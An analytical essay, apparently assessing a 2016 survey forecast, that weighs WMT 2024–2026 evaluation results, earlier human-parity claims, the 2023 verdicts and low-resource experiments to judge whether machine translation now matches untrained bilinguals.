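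The judges should know both languages well, have experience of assessing translations, and compare whole documents without knowing who or what produced them. Judges who don't meet these conditions can reach the opposite result. Crowd workers, for example, tend to favour literal machine translations over human ones that depart from the reference translation, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025).

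Automatic judges have similar problems. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language model that scored translations in the 2026 evaluation. The model gave corrected machine output an average rank of 1.3 and translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3, while human judges scored the from-scratch translations higher. For Egyptian Arabic in 2025, the system with the best automatic scores got 3.2 out of 100 from human judges, while GPT-4.1, with lower automatic scores, got 77.0.

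Before seeing any results, the tester also has to choose a margin δ, the largest shortfall in average score that still counts as "about as good". Let D be the machine's average score minus the bilinguals' on the same documents. The machine passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for D lies above −δ. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test will rarely show one.

One sensible way to choose δ is to measure how much two typical bilinguals' translations differ in quality. Even the human translations that WMT uses as references can differ noticeably. Two English–German references came 1st and 3rd of 16 in 2022, and another two came 6th and 9th of 19 in 2024 (Kim, Park and Kim, *REBEAL*, 2026). The choice of margin can easily decide whether a machine passes. In 2025, the best machine lost to the professional in four of the language pairs that WMT scored out of 100.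 Ignoring sampling error, a margin of 5 points would have turned three of those losses into passes.

### What a result against professionals implies

If professionals translate at least as well as untrained bilinguals on average, a machine that matches or beats professionals also passes the survey's test. A machine that loses to professionals may or may not pass, depending on how much worse the bilinguals are. It probably passes if it loses narrowly, since training and practice presumably improve a translator's work by more than a point or two. If it loses by a wide margin, a direct comparison with bilinguals is needed to find out.

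The assumption can fail, since a bilingual chemist may translate a chemistry paper better than a professional who knows no chemistry. Professional translations also vary in quality. Kim and colleagues found that WMT's judges had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference passages, depending on the languages and year, and Kocmi and colleagues note that their references don't necessarily get the checking that sworn or published translations do. Beating a poor reference is weaker evidence that a system meets the survey's standard, although that standard was also modest.

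### Early claims of parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft (2018) reported that their system translated as well as professionals. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time and shown no significant preference for the professional versions. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) then had professional translators judge the same system, and they favoured the human translations more clearly when they saw whole documents. Toral and colleagues (2018) pointed out that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them easier to translate. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translators did better than the system.

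Popel and colleagues (2020) made a stronger case for English–Czech news. Their judges saw the surrounding text and rated the machine better than a professional agency at preserving meaning, though less fluent. Each claim covered only news and one direction of translation, which is much narrower than "most types of text". But the objections concerned parity with professionals, so a system that fell short of that standard might still have matched an untrained bilingual.

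### The results for 2024 and 2025

In 2024, the year given in the original forecast, the best machine translation system outscored the human reference in all three language pairs that Kim and colleagues examined (English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese). Over the previous two years, the human reference had come first in five of six pairs. The 2024 results are good evidence that machines have achieved the task in those languages, but they don't cover Czech or Arabic.

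The 2025 evaluation included both and was harder. The organisers used texts originally written in the source language, to avoid the problem that Toral and colleagues had identified, and picked the most difficult news, social media and speech documents they could find. The judges saw each passage within its document, marked the errors and scored it from 0 to 100.

| Language pair | Best machine | Professional | Difference |
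|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 84.5 | +4.2 |
| English–Chinese | 88.4 (Algharb) | 82.1 | +6.3 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 78.5 | −1.5 |
| English–Russian | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 70.5 | +12.9 |
| English–Japanese | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 89.2 | −3.4 |
| English–Estonian | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.1 | −4.3 |
| English–Icelandic | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.5 | −9.9 |
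| English–Maasai | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9.6 | +0.2 |

The best machine translation system beat the professional translator in two of the three languages the survey names, and in Chinese ten systems did. These results are less reliable than they look, because one person judged all the Czech translations and the Chinese judges agreed only weakly with one another (a correlation of 0.23 on the passages they all scored).

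The result is least clear for Arabic. GPT-4.1 scored 1.5 points below the professional translator, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, scored only 60.6. The organisers had asked for Egyptian Arabic, but systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic. The survey's wording is just "Arabic", so a tester could choose the standard written form and might well get a better result. Even in Egyptian Arabic, an untrained bilingual would probably score more than 1.5 points below a professional.

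The machine technically won the Maasai comparison, but both translations were close to useless, so the result is no evidence that a machine can match someone fluent in Maasai.

A machine translation researcher also checked part of the Serbian evaluation. Some of the official judges had missed made-up words and marked correct passages as errors, so the researcher rescored 40 documents. Gemini still clearly beat the human translator on both errors and overall score. Exceptionally idiomatic text made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation, roughly 3.5% in Gemini's and 5.7% in one mid-ranked system's.

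None of the 16 language pairs that people judged in 2025 had English as the target, and only three had a source other than English. Someone who requires success on every pair of popular languages would need far more evidence.

In the comparison closest to the survey's question, *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior translators but more than experienced ones, and did worse in languages with less training data. Junior translators are probably better than untrained bilinguals, which suggests that a 2023 system already met the survey's standard in some languages.

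### The results for 2026

Kanojia and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 judgements of 48 entries in the 2026 evaluation. Human translation from scratch had the highest average score, but the overall ranking isn't a fair comparison, because human translations were available in only six of the 16 language pairs they studied and the judges scored different entries on different documents.

Comparisons with Kanojia and colleagues' own entry on the same passages suggest instead that the human translators and the strongest machine systems were about level. The from-scratch translations scored 5.7 points higher than that entry. In the six language pairs with human translations, the six strongest machine systems scored about 5.3 points higher than it on average, with each pair weighted by its number of passages. The comparison between humans and machines is rough because the two figures cover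 different passages.

None of the six pairs had Czech, Chinese or Arabic as the target, so the 2025 results are still the better evidence for the languages named in the survey.

### Where systems still fail

Machine translation is worst for languages with little training data. In 2025, systems asked to translate into Maasai often produced Swahili. In 2026, some systems produced fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

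Material that comes with video or screenshots is another weak point. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on such documents and 88.6 on plain text. Much of this material is transcribed speech, which falls outside the survey's task, but the social media posts fall within it.

Models have trouble with terminology in specialised text. They "still fall well behind human experts" at following expert terms in English–Turkish scientific texts, according to the German university FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026). Untrained bilinguals may not know those terms either.

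Literature is harder to assess. Literary translations received the highest scores of any genre in 2025, including 96.1 for the best English–Czech system. But the English source was two chapters of an amateur story, which the organisers hadn't selected for difficulty, and judges who count errors can miss a flat style. Zhang, Zhao and Eger found in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* that professional translators still did better than language models, whose versions were more literal. It is much less clear whether an untrained bilingual would also beat the models.

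Long documents have had less testing. The two story chapters averaged about 5,000 words each, and judges scored them passage by passage, which could miss a name or tone that changes over a book. Some models also had trouble translating whole documents at once. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the 2025 material that way, but Claude 4 managed only 68%, and the organisers had to give it the rest in paragraphs.

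A machine could fail in several genres or language pairs and still pass, because the survey's wording requires success only on "most" texts and languages. On that reading, the 2025 results make it likely that machines had achieved the untrained-bilingual task by then, and the 2024 results suggest they may have done so a year earlier. The evidence is weaker if the task is taken to require success in every genre or language pair.

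### The verdicts from 2023

Two reviewers of the 2016 forecasts reached the opposite conclusion in 2023. Levermore, writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged in February that AI had achieved none of the three translation tasks. Later that year, Alexander also marked all three as not achieved, without giving reasons. The two verdicts aren't independent, because Alexander had commented on a draft of Levermore's review.

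Levermore explained the verdict on the untrained-bilingual task in reply to a comment. Three bilingual friends, one with a university module in translation, all thought they translated web pages better than AI did. Journalists at Le Monde's English edition still edited translations that agencies had made with an AI tool. An organisation that Levermore knew of still paid bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese.

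This evidence is weak, as Levermore partly acknowledged by calling the friends' opinions "questionable anecdata". People may overrate their own translations, and nobody compared the texts blind. A newspaper edits for publication, a much higher standard than the survey's. The bilingual students are the right comparison group, but their employer may have been slow to change, a possibility Levermore also raised. Another commenter found that machine translation between English and Italian was usually better than their own, except for idioms.

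Levermore also counted a task as achieved only if a lab had publicly done it, whereas the survey asked what a lab could do if it tried. That rule makes a negative verdict more likely, especially for tasks that no lab has a reason to attempt. The verdict on the untrained-bilingual task may still have been right in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, but it is weak evidence about 2024 or later.

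### Experiments close to the Rosetta task

The closest experiment uses Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), often called MTOB, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They graded the results with chrF, which measures how much a translation's letter sequences overlap with those of a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English, and a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

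The Rosetta task allows no grammar book, and it compares the machine with a team of experts instead of one learner. But it is easier in one way, because the bilingual document contains every word of the text.

Criticism of the Kalamang result has made it more relevant to the Rosetta task. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all of the benefit came from the book's translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar. If so, a machine given only a bilingual document could translate nearly as well as one that also had the explanations, provided that the document was long enough.

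Puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students, test a similar skill. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, turned the 2024 problems into 90 questions, 41 of which require a translation. In one, the model gets phrases in Hadza, a language of Tanzania, with their English meanings and has to work out how to say "the male impalas' horns". They describe reasoning as a persistent challenge for language models. But olympiad problems contain just enough clues for a unique answer, which a real document might not, and they involve phrases instead of a whole text.

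A direct test would give a machine and a team of linguists the same bilingual document for a language with no other published material. The Kalamang work suggests that by 2024 a machine could do about as well as one diligent learner, but it doesn't show that a machine could match the team.

### Experiments close to the subtitles task

Researchers have trained systems to translate speech without paired examples. Wang and colleagues at Meta (2022), in *Simple and Effective Unsupervised Speech Translation*, linked a speech recogniser to a translation system and trained both without labelled data. Google's *Translatotron 3* (2023) learned to translate speech between Spanish and English from separate collections of data in each language. Both systems used well-documented languages with plentiful separate speech and text, and neither used the pictures in films.

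How close this comes to the survey's task depends on how one reads the question. The Meta and Google systems are the closest match to the version in which both the speech and the captions are in the new language. They do not show how well the approach would work for a language unlike any the machine already handles.

The easier version, with English captions, is similar to what OpenAI did in 2022, when it trained its Whisper model partly on 125,000 hours of foreign speech paired with English text. A rich lab with unlimited captioned films in one more language could very probably do the same, so on this reading the task was already feasible when Levermore and Alexander marked it as not achieved.
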